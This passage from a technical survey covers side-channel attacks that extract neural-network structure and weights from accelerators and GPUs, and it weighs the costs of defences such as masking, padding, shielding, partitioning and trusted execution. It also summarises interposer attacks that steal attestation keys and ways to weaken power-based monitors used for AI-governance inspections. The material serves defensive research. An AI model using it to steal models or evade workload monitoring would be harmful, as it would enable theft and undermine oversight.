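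Even an API that returns only text reveals something about a model's size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the number of parameters from answers to 1,400 obscure factual questions, on the principle that a model needs more parameters to memorise more facts. A provider can't easily stop this without making the model less useful.

### When measuring a device is legal

Trade-secret law offers little protection for the design of a network inside a product on public sale. The US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A network's configuration can qualify. But the Act prohibits acquiring a secret only if the means are improper, such as theft, misrepresentation, electronic espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy, and it expressly excludes reverse engineering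 from its definition of improper means.

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, similarly allows anyone to learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty restricts them. A competitor who buys a smart camera and measures its emissions is therefore normally within trade-secret law in both places. Breaking the encryption on the camera's storage is riskier, because separate laws restrict bypassing the locks on copyrighted works.

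In the EU, a valid contractual promise not to reverse-engineer a product removes the permission to do so under the trade secrets directive. But a 2009 directive on computer programs lets a lawful user observe and test a running program to learn the ideas behind it, even if a contract forbids this. It is unclear whether a trained network counts as a program.

In the United States, a buyer who ignores such a term can face a claim for breach of contract. It is less clear whether the buyer has also used improper means. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that breaking a licence's ban on reverse engineering did not by itself amount to improper means.

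Permission to study a product may not cover an attacker who never had it. In *DuPont v. Christopher* (1970), a US appeals court ruled that photographing an unfinished chemical plant from an aeroplane was an improper way to learn its secret process, even though the photographers had stayed in public airspace. A company could make the same argument against someone who records emissions from its GPUs through an office wall. If the attacker posed as maintenance staff to get close, the company could also allege misrepresentation. The EU directive also prohibits unauthorised access to a company's files and materials, and other conduct contrary to honest commercial practices.

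A cloud customer who spies on a neighbour's network has lawful access only to their own rented share of the machine, and may be breaking the provider's terms and computer-misuse laws. The legal position of someone who only queries a public API is less settled, because the provider supplies the answers voluntarily but its terms often forbid using them to extract the model. Carlini and colleagues avoided the question by getting OpenAI's approval before they extracted any weights.

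## Hiding the configuration: changes to the schedule, the circuit and the enclosure

Most defences for neural-network chips come from cryptography, where the secret is a number, so they weaken the link between the values inside a chip and its power consumption or emissions. A network's configuration leaks through how long each layer runs and how much data it moves. The layer's dimensions largely determine both, whatever values the chip is processing, so a chip can protect its weights well and still reveal the network's configuration.

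### Masking

Masking splits each secret value into random shares. *BlackJack* states that all the shares together must determine the secret, but any smaller group must be statistically independent of it. Because neural networks mostly multiply and add, a chip can use shares that add up to the value, with sums that wrap around at a fixed limit. If the limit is 256, the chip can split the value 37 into 200, chosen at random, and 93, because their sum, 293, wraps around to 37. To multiply by a weight of 3, it multiplies each share separately. The products wrap around to 88 and 23, which add up to 111, or 3 × 37.

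The circuit never handles 37 or 111 directly, and it picks a new random number for every inference. Ordinary correlation power analysis then fails, because the attacker's predicted running sum no longer matches any number in the chip. An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, but this usually takes many more traces, and the designer can add a third share in response.

Activation functions are harder to mask. ReLU depends on the sign of the whole value, which neither share reveals alone. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019), the first masked design for neural networks, uses special circuits for this step, which account for most of the added logic. Its FPGA design processes the two shares one after the other, so an inference takes 7,248 clock cycles instead of 3,192. To reduce overhead, it masks only part of the calculation.

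The same researchers masked a whole network in *BoMaNet* (2020). Inference took only 3.5 per cent longer than without masking, but the circuit was 5.9 times as large. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) presents a later version, which was about 3 per cent slower than an unmasked design and needed 5.4 times as many logic elements and 6.8 times as many registers. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) mentions another design, based on modular arithmetic, that passed tests with up to a million traces. MaskedNet, BoMaNet and the modular design all run binarised networks, in which each weight and intermediate result is one of two values. Masking the 8-bit arithmetic of an Edge TPU would be a different task, and only the chip's manufacturer could do it.

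None of this hides the network's structure. MaskedNet doubles the number of intermediate values each layer stores, so an attacker who watches the memory traffic can halve the count and proceed as before. An attacker who uses templates doesn't need to know about the masking if they can record the templates on the same masked chip. Hua, Zhang and Suh recovered structures from an accelerator that encrypted all its data in memory. They used the addresses and times of memory accesses, which masking would also have left visible.

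Masking does prevent one attack on the network's structure, in which the attacker infers a kernel's size by feeding in images with a single non-zero value. Random shares contain few zeros, so a chip that skips zeros has few to skip, and its memory traffic stops depending on the input. The chip also loses the time and energy savings from skipping zeros.

### Shuffling and balanced circuits

Hiding leaves the values as they are and makes their effects harder to measure. BlackJack, for example, adds hardware that shuffles the order of multiplications, so an attacker no longer knows when the chip uses a particular weight. On a small ARM-based chip, this increases running time by 0.56 per cent and area by 2.46 per cent, far less than masking does. The number of multiplications stays the same, so the running time still depends on the kernel size. Shuffling is better suited to chips that do one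 multiplication at a time than to an Edge TPU, which does thousands at once and so has much less order to randomise.

Balanced logic makes the same number of bits switch in every operation, so one multiplication looks like another. An attacker can still tell when the array is busy and when it is waiting, unless the circuits also keep switching during the gaps between layers. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, balanced logic increases circuit area and running time.

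Varying how long the activation function takes to run is a form of hiding that protects a hyperparameter, the choice of function. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) proposes this method, noting that shuffling multiplications doesn't stop an attacker from identifying the function by its running time. On an ARM microcontroller, the overhead for a fully connected layer with 4,096 neurons was between 2.8 and 11 per cent. An accelerator that computes ReLU in a fixed number of cycles has less need for this protection.

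### Several sets of weights on the Edge TPU

Masking and shuffling require new circuits or low-level control that the Edge TPU does not offer. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian et al.) protects weights on existing Edge TPUs. Several versions of each layer's weights are trained, and the chip uses a randomly chosen version of each layer at each inference. With V versions of each of L layers, there are V^L possible networks. An attacker who compares thousands of inferences can no longer assume they all used the same weights.

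The group's threat model assumes that the attacker already knows the hyperparameters, so the method protects only the weights.

For each small batch of training examples, the software picks one version of each layer at random and updates only the weights of the chosen versions. Each version therefore learns to work with every version of the neighbouring layers. An extra term in the training objective is meant to make the versions differ. The published formula subtracts a measure of their similarity from a quantity that training minimises, which would make them more similar, so the sign is probably a misprint.

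The Edge TPU can't execute an instruction such as "if the random number is 2, use version 2", so the defence selects a version by arithmetic. With three versions X, Y and Z, the chip computes 0·X + 1·Y + 0·Z to select Y. This works for fully connected layers, but the compiler requires the weights of a convolution to stay fixed. For convolutions, the chip therefore computes all the versions in random order, multiplies the unwanted results by zero and adds everything up. With V versions, each protected convolution runs V times, and an attacker who sees V similar layers in a row could detect the defence.

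#### The leakage test

To measure the leakage, the group recorded one set of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs. A standard test, Welch's t-test, compares them at each moment in the trace:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

μ is the mean reading, σ² the variance and N the number of traces, and the subscripts f and r mark fixed and random inputs. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates leakage. Suppose the means are 10.1 and 10.0, and both variances are 4. With 10,000 traces in each set, t is about 3.5 and the chip passes, but with 40,000 in each set, t is about 7.1 and it fails. Switching between versions of the weights adds variance. If it raised both variances to 16, t with 40,000 traces in each set would fall to about 3.5.

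The group also derived an upper limit for the score:

t ≤ t₁ / √( ((V − 1)/V) × c × d² + 1 )

Here t₁ is the score without protection, d is the distance between the two most similar versions, and c is a constant that the developer finds by measuring one protected network. The factor (V − 1)/V is 1/2 for two versions and 7/8 for eight, so after the first few versions, making them more different helps more than adding more. In the experiments, the closest versions also became more alike as V increased. The predicted scores differed from the measured ones by 12 on average, so the formula is only a rough guide when the target is 4.5.

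#### Results and costs

The table shows four of the protected networks.

| Network | Protection | Possible combinations | Accuracy before and after | Inference time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit reader | 2 layers, 2 versions | 4 | 96.6%, 97.2% | 3.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Small digit reader | 2 layers, 8 versions | 64 | 96.6%, 96.1% | 5.1 times | 4.3 times |
| Small network for CIFAR-10 | 6 layers, 2 versions | 64 | 72.4%, 71.9% | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
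| EfficientNet-EdgeTPU (S) | 2 layers, 3 versions | 9 | 87.4%, 87.1% | 3.2 times | 1.04 times |

Most changes in accuracy were below one percentage point, though the digit reader lost 1.3 points with four versions. Kurian and colleagues describe the overhead as growing linearly with the number of versions. In the digit reader, inference time and model size jumped with the second version and then grew more slowly. Training time grew much faster than linearly, from 1.9 times the original with two versions to 30 times with eight. The training software compares every pair of versions, and the number of pairs rises from 1 to 28. EfficientNet took more than three times as long per image even though the group protected only two of its 63 layers.

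With two versions, the highest score in the digit reader's second layer fell from 312 to 101, but in the first layer it fell only from 155 to 152. The first layer receives the input directly, and varying the weights does not hide the input. In EfficientNet, the highest scores in the two protected layers fell by 71 and 49 per cent. The digit reader's scores were still far above 4.5, and EfficientNet's had started far above it, so the group also trained a digit reader with eight versions and much stronger pressure to make them differ. Most of its second layer then scored below 4.5, although the peak was slightly above. The first layer still peaked at 42.

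That last test used 20,000 traces, whereas the earlier tests on the digit reader used 100,000. When the means really differ, t grows with the square root of the number of traces. A score of 4.5 from 20,000 traces would be about 10 from 100,000, so part of the improvement comes from the smaller sample.

The evaluation relies on these scores rather than on an attempt to extract the protected weights. An attacker needs only one version of each layer, because all the versions are compatible. If only one inference in V uses the version the attacker is targeting, and the others are unrelated to it, the correlation falls to about 1/V of its original value and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of about V². EfficientNet would then require nine times as many traces. This would seriously delay an attack that already needs millions of traces, but would not prevent it.

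A perfectly masked network could pass a fixed-versus-random test and still reveal its configuration. Fixed and random inputs pass through the same layers, so any part of the trace that depends only on those layers cancels out when the test subtracts one mean from the other. To test whether a chip hides the number of filters, for example, an evaluator would have to compare traces from networks with different numbers of filters.

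### Disrupting the recovery of the structure

To recover the configuration, an attacker has to find the layers, recognise their types and work out their dimensions. Each change below interferes with at least one of these steps. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian and colleagues suggested the first six but tested none of them.

| Change | What it disrupts | Who can make it | Suggested in *TPUXtract*? |
|---|---|---|---|
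| Dummy operations before the first layer | Finding where the first layer starts | The developer or device maker | Yes, untested |
| Dummy operations between random layers | Following the sequence of layers | Whoever controls the software on the device | Yes, untested |
| Random layer order | Knowing which layer feeds the next | The compiler's maker, or a developer who compiles several versions | Yes, untested |
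| Other operations at the same time | Recognising a layer's signal | The device maker or the operator of a server | Yes, untested |
| An ensemble of models | Isolating one model's signal | The developer | Yes, untested |
| Merged layers | Finding boundaries and listing the right candidates | Whoever can modify the neural-network library | Yes, untested |
| Split layers | Counting layers and filters | The developer | No |
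| Padding to common sizes | Reading exact dimensions | The developer | No |

The Edge TPU attack assumes that the first layer begins when the signal first exceeds 80 per cent of its maximum. Running extra computation while the input is being prepared would trigger this rule too early. The attacker can get around this simply by sliding the first-layer templates along the whole beginning of the trace instead.

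Dummy layers at random positions hinder the attack more, because it normally uses a single recording of the victim. Suppose the software inserts a dummy layer before each of MobileNet V1's 28 layers with a probability of one half, choosing afresh at each inference. This would add 14 layers on average, and inference would take 50 per cent longer if they were as large as the real ones. But an attacker with ten recordings could keep only the layers that appear in all of them. A dummy in any one position has a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in all ten, so the chance that any dummy remains is less than 3 per cent. If the dummy layers instead stayed in the same place, the attacker would recover a network with some useless layers, but could probably still train it.

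The chip can change the order of layers only where a network has branches, because in a simple chain every layer needs the previous one's output. A typical block of Inception V1 has four branches, one with a single layer and three with two layers each. The chip can run these seven layers in 630 different orders. Reordering them takes little extra arithmetic, but some results have to stay in memory longer. The attacker still sees the same seven layers each time, and can try each template with every input available at that point.

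Running other operations during inference adds activity that the attacker can't easily separate from the victim's. Xiao and colleagues also recommend this defence against their own attack, using dummy inferences as the other operations. They cite an earlier study in which it was effective, but warn that it can greatly increase inference time. On a GPU that is already fully busy, a dummy network as large as the real one would roughly halve the number of requests served. The attacker could still record many inferences and average out the changing dummy work, or train a classifier on traces that mix real and dummy work. If the attacker's program shares the hardware with the victim's, partitioning that hardware is a more direct defence.

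An ensemble runs several models and combines their answers. Kurian and colleagues expect this to obscure the individual layers, but if the chip runs the models one after another, an attacker may be able to recover each in turn. Every additional model would also add computation to each inference.

Merging layers has the clearest effect on an attacker who uses templates. If a chip mixed the work of two layers so thoroughly that they left a single pattern, the attacker would have to try pairs of candidates. The published list has 528 candidates that are not fully connected layers, which make 278,784 pairs. At the group's speed, recording every pair would take almost six days, compared with about a quarter of an hour for the individual candidates. An attacker could shorten this by trying common pairs first. Merging only a convolution with its ReLU did little to stop Xiao and colleagues' classifier.

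Splitting is easier for a developer. For example, two 64-filter layers that read the same input can replace one 128-filter layer. The number of multiplications stays the same, though the chip may have to read the input twice. The attacker then recovers two small layers instead of the original one. But the recovered network can compute the same functions as the original, so it is just as useful for training a copy or making adversarial examples.

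NeurObfuscator, a research tool from 2021, automates several such changes. It splits, widens and merges layers without changing the network's outputs, and searches for a combination that misleads the attacker while keeping the added running time under a set limit. An attacker who has the same tool could run it on many networks and train a classifier on the results.

### Padding a layer to a common size

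A developer can hide the exact number of filters by rounding it up to a size that many networks share. A 3×3 layer with 96 input maps and 96 filters that produces 56×56 maps needs 56 × 56 × 9 × 96 × 96, or about 260 million, multiplications. Rounding both numbers up to 128 raises this to about 462 million, an increase by a factor of (128/96)² = 1.78. The number of weights grows by the same factor, from 82,944 to 147,456, while the number of feature maps grows by a third. The network's answers don't change if the extra filters contain only zeros and have no bias, and the next layer ignores their output.

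Padding may increase the running time by less than it increases the number of weights. On the idealised 64 by 64 array from the timing examples, 96 and 128 filters both need two blocks of columns. The 96 × 9 = 864 weight positions before padding need 14 blocks of rows, and the 128 × 9 = 1,152 positions after padding need 18. The layer therefore goes from 28 passes through the array to 36 and takes about 29 per cent longer.

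If the developer rounds the number of filters in every layer up to the next power of two, the attacker sees 128 filters whether the original had 65, 96 or 128. Hiding kernel sizes takes more computation. A border of zeros can make a 3×3 kernel look like a 5×5 kernel, but this takes 25/9, or about 2.78, times as many multiplications. Widening the layer as well brings the total to 4.9 times the original.

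Zeros can reveal the padding. A chip that skips them spends less time on the extra work, or none, and even on other chips they cause less switching. A developer can avoid this by giving the extra filters ordinary weights, in identical pairs, and having the next layer multiply each pair's two output maps by opposite weights so that their contributions cancel.

An attacker who knows the rounding rule can apply it to every published network and look for a match. The number and order of the layers would often be enough to identify the design. If the network is unpublished, the attacker can still use the padded version as a workable design to train. Padding is therefore most useful for hiding small differences between similar networks.

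### Shielding, filtering and jamming

A metal enclosure or absorbing material can block emissions, and filters can smooth the current a chip draws. These measures weaken the whole signal, so they hide the network's structure as well as its values, and they hardly slow the chip. Mohammadi and colleagues describe them as expensive and used mainly in military and industrial equipment, but give no measurements of how well they protect a neural network.

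Metal shielding works best when the attacker can't open the enclosure. An office can keep its shielded computers behind a locked door, but someone who owns a smart camera can remove its cover. The shielding also has to cover cables and ventilation openings, because signals can escape through them.

A supply filter hides fast signals better than slow ones. A simple filter that begins to act at 20 kHz reduces variations at 1 MHz to about 2 per cent of their amplitude, but leaves those at 1 kHz almost unchanged. It would therefore blur short layers more than long ones. An attacker who averages repeated traces would need about 2,500 times as many to make up for a reduction to 2 per cent, if the noise in the measuring equipment stayed the same. An attacker who has the device would find it easier to move the probe to the chip's side of the filter.

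GPU manufacturers already spread the emissions from their clocks over a range of frequencies to avoid interfering with other equipment. Xiao and colleagues could still detect the emissions several metres away. Spreading lowers the peak at any one frequency but does not remove the pattern that the network imposes on the signal.

They also suggest jamming, which masks the GPU's emissions with other radio signals. Their evidence is the test with a busy Wi-Fi access point, which at one metre lowered the attack's scores by 8.7 percentage points in layer segmentation and 7.7 in hyperparameter estimation. At two metres, the losses were only 0.5 and 2.9 points. The access point was transmitting at 5.18 GHz, close to the 5 GHz at which the attacker was listening. A transmitter built for jamming could disrupt the attack much more.

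The GPU's signal spans 5 to 6 GHz, and a jammer would have to cover all of it, because the attacker could otherwise listen on the frequencies left clear. Jamming the whole range would disrupt the office's own Wi-Fi, and many countries prohibit deliberate jamming. The attacker could also point a directional antenna at the GPU to pick up less of the interference.

### Signals that an inspector may need

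Some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on the same leakage. For example, an operator might promise to use certain GPUs only for inference, and an inspector would need to check that the operator is not secretly training a model on them. Software on the machine can send false readings, but readings from the inspector's own sensor on the power cable are harder to fake.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier used five seconds of this recording to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work, with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. The GPU's weight updates made training stand out.

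*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a way to detect undeclared training without needing examples of it. The operator declares what the GPU will run, the inspector records the current during that work, and a monitor raises an alarm if the current later looks different. The method detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, so its conditions were far from those of a real training cluster.

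An operator who suppressed the supply signal to protect a network's configuration would also deny it to the inspector. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the signal's useful content lies below about 20 kHz. On an Edge TPU, a typical layer lasts 5 to 8 microseconds, so a filter could blur the layers and leave slower changes intact. A filter can't separate layers from slower changes as cleanly for large GPU workloads. Xiao and colleagues' recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average. A 50-layer network that took that long would spend about 2.4 milliseconds on each layer, which would put the sequence of layers in the range the inspector needs.

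An operator who adds dummy operations would have to declare them and let the inspector record them, because Kimpson's monitor treats all undeclared work as suspicious. But anything in these reference recordings can change what the monitor accepts. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected one of the hidden training runs at all. The inspector would therefore have to make sure that work declared as dummy inference was not training.

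Shielding a room conflicts much less with inspection, because the inspector's probe can sit inside the shield. The operator would still have to trust the inspector with recordings that might reveal something about the network's structure. Limiting the probe to slower signals would reduce that risk. Kimpson recorded about 200,000 readings per second, while Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 10 million. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they reduced their sampling rate 256-fold.

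## Isolation and access control on shared accelerators

Operators who can't change what a chip leaks can still restrict who measures it. They can give each customer a separate GPU, lock a device so that it runs only approved software, or encrypt a customer's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Side channels weaken all three measures. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that attackers in shared clouds can use side channels without breaching the standard hardware isolation.

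### Separate GPUs, partitions and time-slicing

The fewer parts customers have in common, the less they can learn about one another, but the more capacity stands idle.

| Arrangement | Caches and memory channels | Links | Clock and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Common, mostly at different moments | Common | Common |
| Hardware partitions (NVIDIA's MIG) | Separate, except for some address-translation circuits | Common connection to the server | Common power limit and clock settings |
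| One GPU per customer | Separate on the GPU, but often common in the server's main memory | Often common inside the server | Separate clock, common power supply |

MIG's separate caches and memory channels should remove most of the contention that Motta's spy programs measured. But on the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, all partitions share the last-level store of address translations, and two cooperating programs can send messages through it. Two other attacks also worked despite the separation, Nazaraliyev and colleagues' through the common driver and Song and colleagues' through the server's main memory, but neither recovered individual layers. On this evidence, separation makes it much harder to reconstruct an unknown design, but does less to stop an attacker from recognising a public one.

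Partitioning wastes some of the chip. The A100 has 108 computing units, and seven partitions get 14 each, so 10 units (9 per cent) do nothing. Each of the seven also gets an eighth of the memory, which leaves the last eighth unused.

The larger drawback is idle time. If seven customers each need a tenth of a GPU on average, one time-sliced GPU can serve them all and is busy 70 per cent of the time. Seven partitions also fit on one GPU and are each busy about 77 per cent of the time, but a request that could have used the whole chip takes nearly eight times as long. Giving every customer a separate GPU requires seven, each idle 90 per cent of the time. A company whose language model keeps hundreds of GPUs busy day and night avoids this problem because it would rent whole machines anyway.

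That company's own customers still share the model and the software that serves it. Brachfeld (2026), in *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, reports that researchers led by the University of Maryland found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session, an error that dividing the hardware would not prevent.

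### Counters, power readings and voltage sensors

Operators can also restrict access to the hardware counters that attackers use, as the default limits on NVIDIA's performance counters and Intel's energy counters do. These restrictions also hinder honest developers, who need the same counters to find out why their programs are slow.

Restricting counters doesn't stop a program from timing its own work, which was all Motta's attack required. Blocking access to the clock wouldn't help much either, because a program can run a second thread that only counts, and use that count as a clock.

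GPU drivers often let any user read the card's total power consumption. On a partitioned GPU, that total includes other tenants' workloads, so an operator has reason to withhold it. A milder measure is to update the reading less often. If a network takes 5 milliseconds to run and the reading updates every 100 milliseconds, each reading averages over 20 runs and doesn't show individual layers. The average might still be enough to recognise a known network.

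On a shared FPGA, the operator can inspect each customer's circuit before loading it. Older voltage sensors use a ring oscillator, a loop of logic whose output keeps switching between 0 and 1, more slowly when the voltage drops. A checker can trace every path through the circuit and reject the circuit if any path returns to its starting point without passing through a register (a storage element that waits for the clock). Amazon's cloud applies a rule of this kind.

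The delay chain that Lomet and colleagues used contains no loop and resembles the carry chain in an ordinary adder, so a rule strict enough to exclude it would also reject many legitimate designs. Giving each customer a whole FPGA, as Amazon does, is simpler. Boards in the same server may still share a power supply, but much less of the signal should reach a sensor on another board.

### Locked boot and signed models

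A smart camera's owner has physical access to the device, so the manufacturer has to restrict what the owner can run on it. With secure boot, code in the chip's permanent memory checks the signature on the next program against a key fixed in the chip at the factory. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the camera's application, which accepts only model files that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer can also encrypt the stored model with a key that the chip releases only after these checks pass.

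This stops the owner from copying the model file. It also blocks Kurian and colleagues' method on that camera, because the camera will not run the candidate layers. The attacker can still record the camera's own network, but has no templates to compare it with.

An attacker may be able to solve this problem with an unlocked board that has the same chip, such as Coral's development board. *Time to leak* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a cross-device attack on an edge accelerator that used inference time to identify a network from a family of well-known designs. Timing probably transfers between boards more easily than electromagnetic traces do, because two chips of the same type take about the same number of cycles whatever board and casing surround them. A manufacturer could prevent this by using an accelerator that is never sold unlocked, but it would have to give up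 cheap, standard parts.

The lock also depends on the code in permanent memory, which the manufacturer can't replace after the chip leaves the factory. The New Indian Express reports that in 2026 Kaspersky, a security company, disclosed a flaw in this code on several Qualcomm chips. In some cases the flaw could give an attacker full control of the device.

### Trusted execution on a GPU

Locked boot protects a manufacturer from the device's owner. In the cloud, a network's developer may want the same protection from the company that owns the servers. A trusted execution environment is meant to provide it. According to *TEE.fail*, the project page for an attack described below, the versions from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are designed to protect entire virtual machines or GPUs.

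In the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's H100, the server's CPU uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to keep the customer's virtual machine encrypted in main memory. The GPU driver, which runs inside that virtual machine, encrypts the model again and places it in a buffer outside the protected area. The GPU fetches the model over the PCIe bus and decrypts it. The weights then stay unencrypted in the GPU's in-package memory, which the hardware blocks the host from reading. The H100 also disables its performance counters in this mode.

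Bus traffic must be encrypted, or an attacker could copy the model from it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the Hermes attack, which extracted complete networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic.

Before sending the model, its developer can ask for an attestation report, a signed list of fingerprints of the software and settings with which the processor and the GPU started. The signing key belongs to the chip, and the chip's maker certifies it. A valid report proves that genuine chips started known software in protected mode. It doesn't show who can touch the machine, whether someone has attached a probe, or what a neighbour can learn by timing a cache. Developers typically release the model's decryption key only after checking the report.

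Designers are extending trusted execution from processors to many kinds of accelerator (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *FlexServe* (2026) does so for a phone's neural-network chip. The chip switches between an open and a protected mode. In protected mode, a small monitor program blocks the phone's operating system from reaching the chip and lets the chip access only protected memory. Other apps can't use the chip while it is in this mode, so an app that repeatedly requests it could presumably still measure how long the protected network ran.

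Accelerators with separate memory chips have to encrypt that memory and check that nobody has changed it. *SeDA* (2025) identifies the encryption circuits and the extra memory traffic for checking as the two main overheads. For example, if the accelerator stores an 8-byte check value with every 64-byte block, traffic rises by an eighth.

Even with isolated memory, a program still shares the processor's caches and timing with other programs. In single-stepping, a malicious operator interrupts the protected program after almost every instruction and measures each step separately. Intel had stopped all known single-stepping attacks on TDX, but *TDXploit* made them work again, with a success rate above 99.99 per cent. If a network runs on the processor itself, single-stepping could make cache measurements much more precise.

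### The cost of hiding memory accesses

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its size, timing or destination address, so the host of a protected GPU can see how large each encrypted transfer is. If loading a model transfers 1.4 gigabytes and each weight takes two bytes, the model has about 700 million weights. Once all the weights are in the GPU's package, little more than prompts and answers crosses the bus, so the host's operator learns the model's size but not the dimensions of its layers.

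An accelerator with external memory chips exposes much more, because the memory addresses it accesses reveal the size of every layer. Oblivious memory hides these addresses by making every access look random. Path ORAM, a common design, arranges memory as a tree of buckets that each hold up to four blocks. Each block is assigned to a random branch and can be in any bucket from the root to the end of that branch. To read or write a block, the chip reads every bucket along the branch, assigns the block to a new random branch, re-encrypts everything and writes the buckets back, so reads and writes look the same.

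The inputs, weights and outputs of the 3×3 layer on large maps from the timing examples take up 438,272 bytes, or 6,848 blocks of 64 bytes. A tree for that many blocks has 13 levels, so each access reads 52 blocks and writes 52. If the layer accesses each block once, the traffic grows from 0.44 to about 46 megabytes. At 10 gigabytes per second, moving the data takes 4.6 milliseconds, about 80 times as long as the layer's multiplications.

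Even then, the attacker can count accesses. The 3×3 layer on small maps needs only 5,440 blocks, so a pause between layers would let the attacker tell the two apart. To hide the difference, the chip would have to add dummy accesses at a steady rate. Full oblivious memory is therefore hard to justify for most neural networks. Their accesses follow a schedule fixed in advance, so a designer can use measures with less overhead, such as scrambled addresses and some dummy traffic, and accept weaker protection.

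### Attacks on the processors behind GPU protection

Because a protected GPU depends on the server's processor, an attacker who defeats TDX or SEV-SNP may not need to attack the GPU. Researchers defeated such protections in 2025 and 2026 using interposers, small circuit boards inserted between a processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of the interposer | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
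| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Reads encrypted data | Theft of the keys that sign attestation reports for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | $50 | Redirects memory addresses | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads encrypted data | Theft of keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Drops writes | Control of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX |

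WireTap and TEE.fail work because these processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same bits. Intel explains that an attacker who knows some of the values can build a dictionary to translate encrypted data back to the original values. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail also worked against AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which prevents the host's software from reading the encrypted data. The interposer reads it directly from the bus instead.

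The stolen signing keys matter most for neural networks because they let an attacker forge a report that an unprotected machine is protected. A developer who trusts the report will send that machine the key to the model. The attacker then gets the complete model, including its weights, without having to infer its layers from memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes the same danger for NVIDIA's GPU protection.

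DDRop exploits a different weakness, which is that Intel and AMD check that memory is encrypted but not that it holds the latest value. Researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) say the companies omitted this freshness check so they could protect larger memories. The interposer forces an error on the command bus and cuts the wire that would report it (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). The memory module discards the write, and the processor later reads the old value as if it were current.

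On TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that should have cleared a new page table, the list of memory a virtual machine may use. The table kept entries the attacker had left there, so the attacker's virtual machine could reach any memory. The researchers also overwrote a launch measurement, the fingerprint that attestation relies on, which would let a machine under the attacker's control pass as a trusted one. They demonstrated reading a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief access to the hardware.

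Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that it plans no mitigation. That wording is broad enough to cover a probe that measures power or emissions. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) also leaves interposer attacks out of scope. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

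The exclusion is reasonable if the customer trusts the people in the data centre and worries only about hacked software. But cloud companies offer these products to keep data private even from themselves, and the companies' staff can open the servers. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, lists maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to the hardware.

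In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto and ETH Zurich disclosed two attacks on SEV-SNP, Heracles and Relocate-Vote, that use only malicious host software and need no probe. AMD released mitigations. In 2026 it patched a flaw that, according to The New Indian Express, could let a malicious cloud provider read encrypted virtual machines and forge attestations. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, whereas adding a freshness check would require redesigning how the processor encrypts memory.

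Other chips in a server can also read its main memory. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes an attack by the security company Eclypsium that uses a data processing unit, a chip that handles networking and other tasks in a data centre. An attacker who controls this chip can read and change a model in main memory in less than a minute if the operator has disabled certain protections. NVIDIA says strong memory protections block the attack.

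### Accelerators that read another program's memory

Edge accelerators can have a similar weakness. An operating system normally stops one app from reading another's memory, but the accelerator may have access to both. A malicious app can then use the accelerator to read or write the other app's memory, in a confused deputy attack. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) examined accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip, and found the attack feasible on six of the seven. They estimate that it affects over 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices.

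The New Indian Express credits the study to New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. That may be a mistake, because the paper's listing gives no affiliations and Danduri's slides are on a Purdue University laboratory's website.

Danduri's slides, also titled *Speed Kills*, use an NXP chip to explain the weakness. An app writes commands into memory it shares with the accelerator, and the commands contain the addresses of the data to process. The accelerator has one set of page tables for all apps and keeps no record of which app sent which command, so it can't check whether an address belongs to the app that supplied it.

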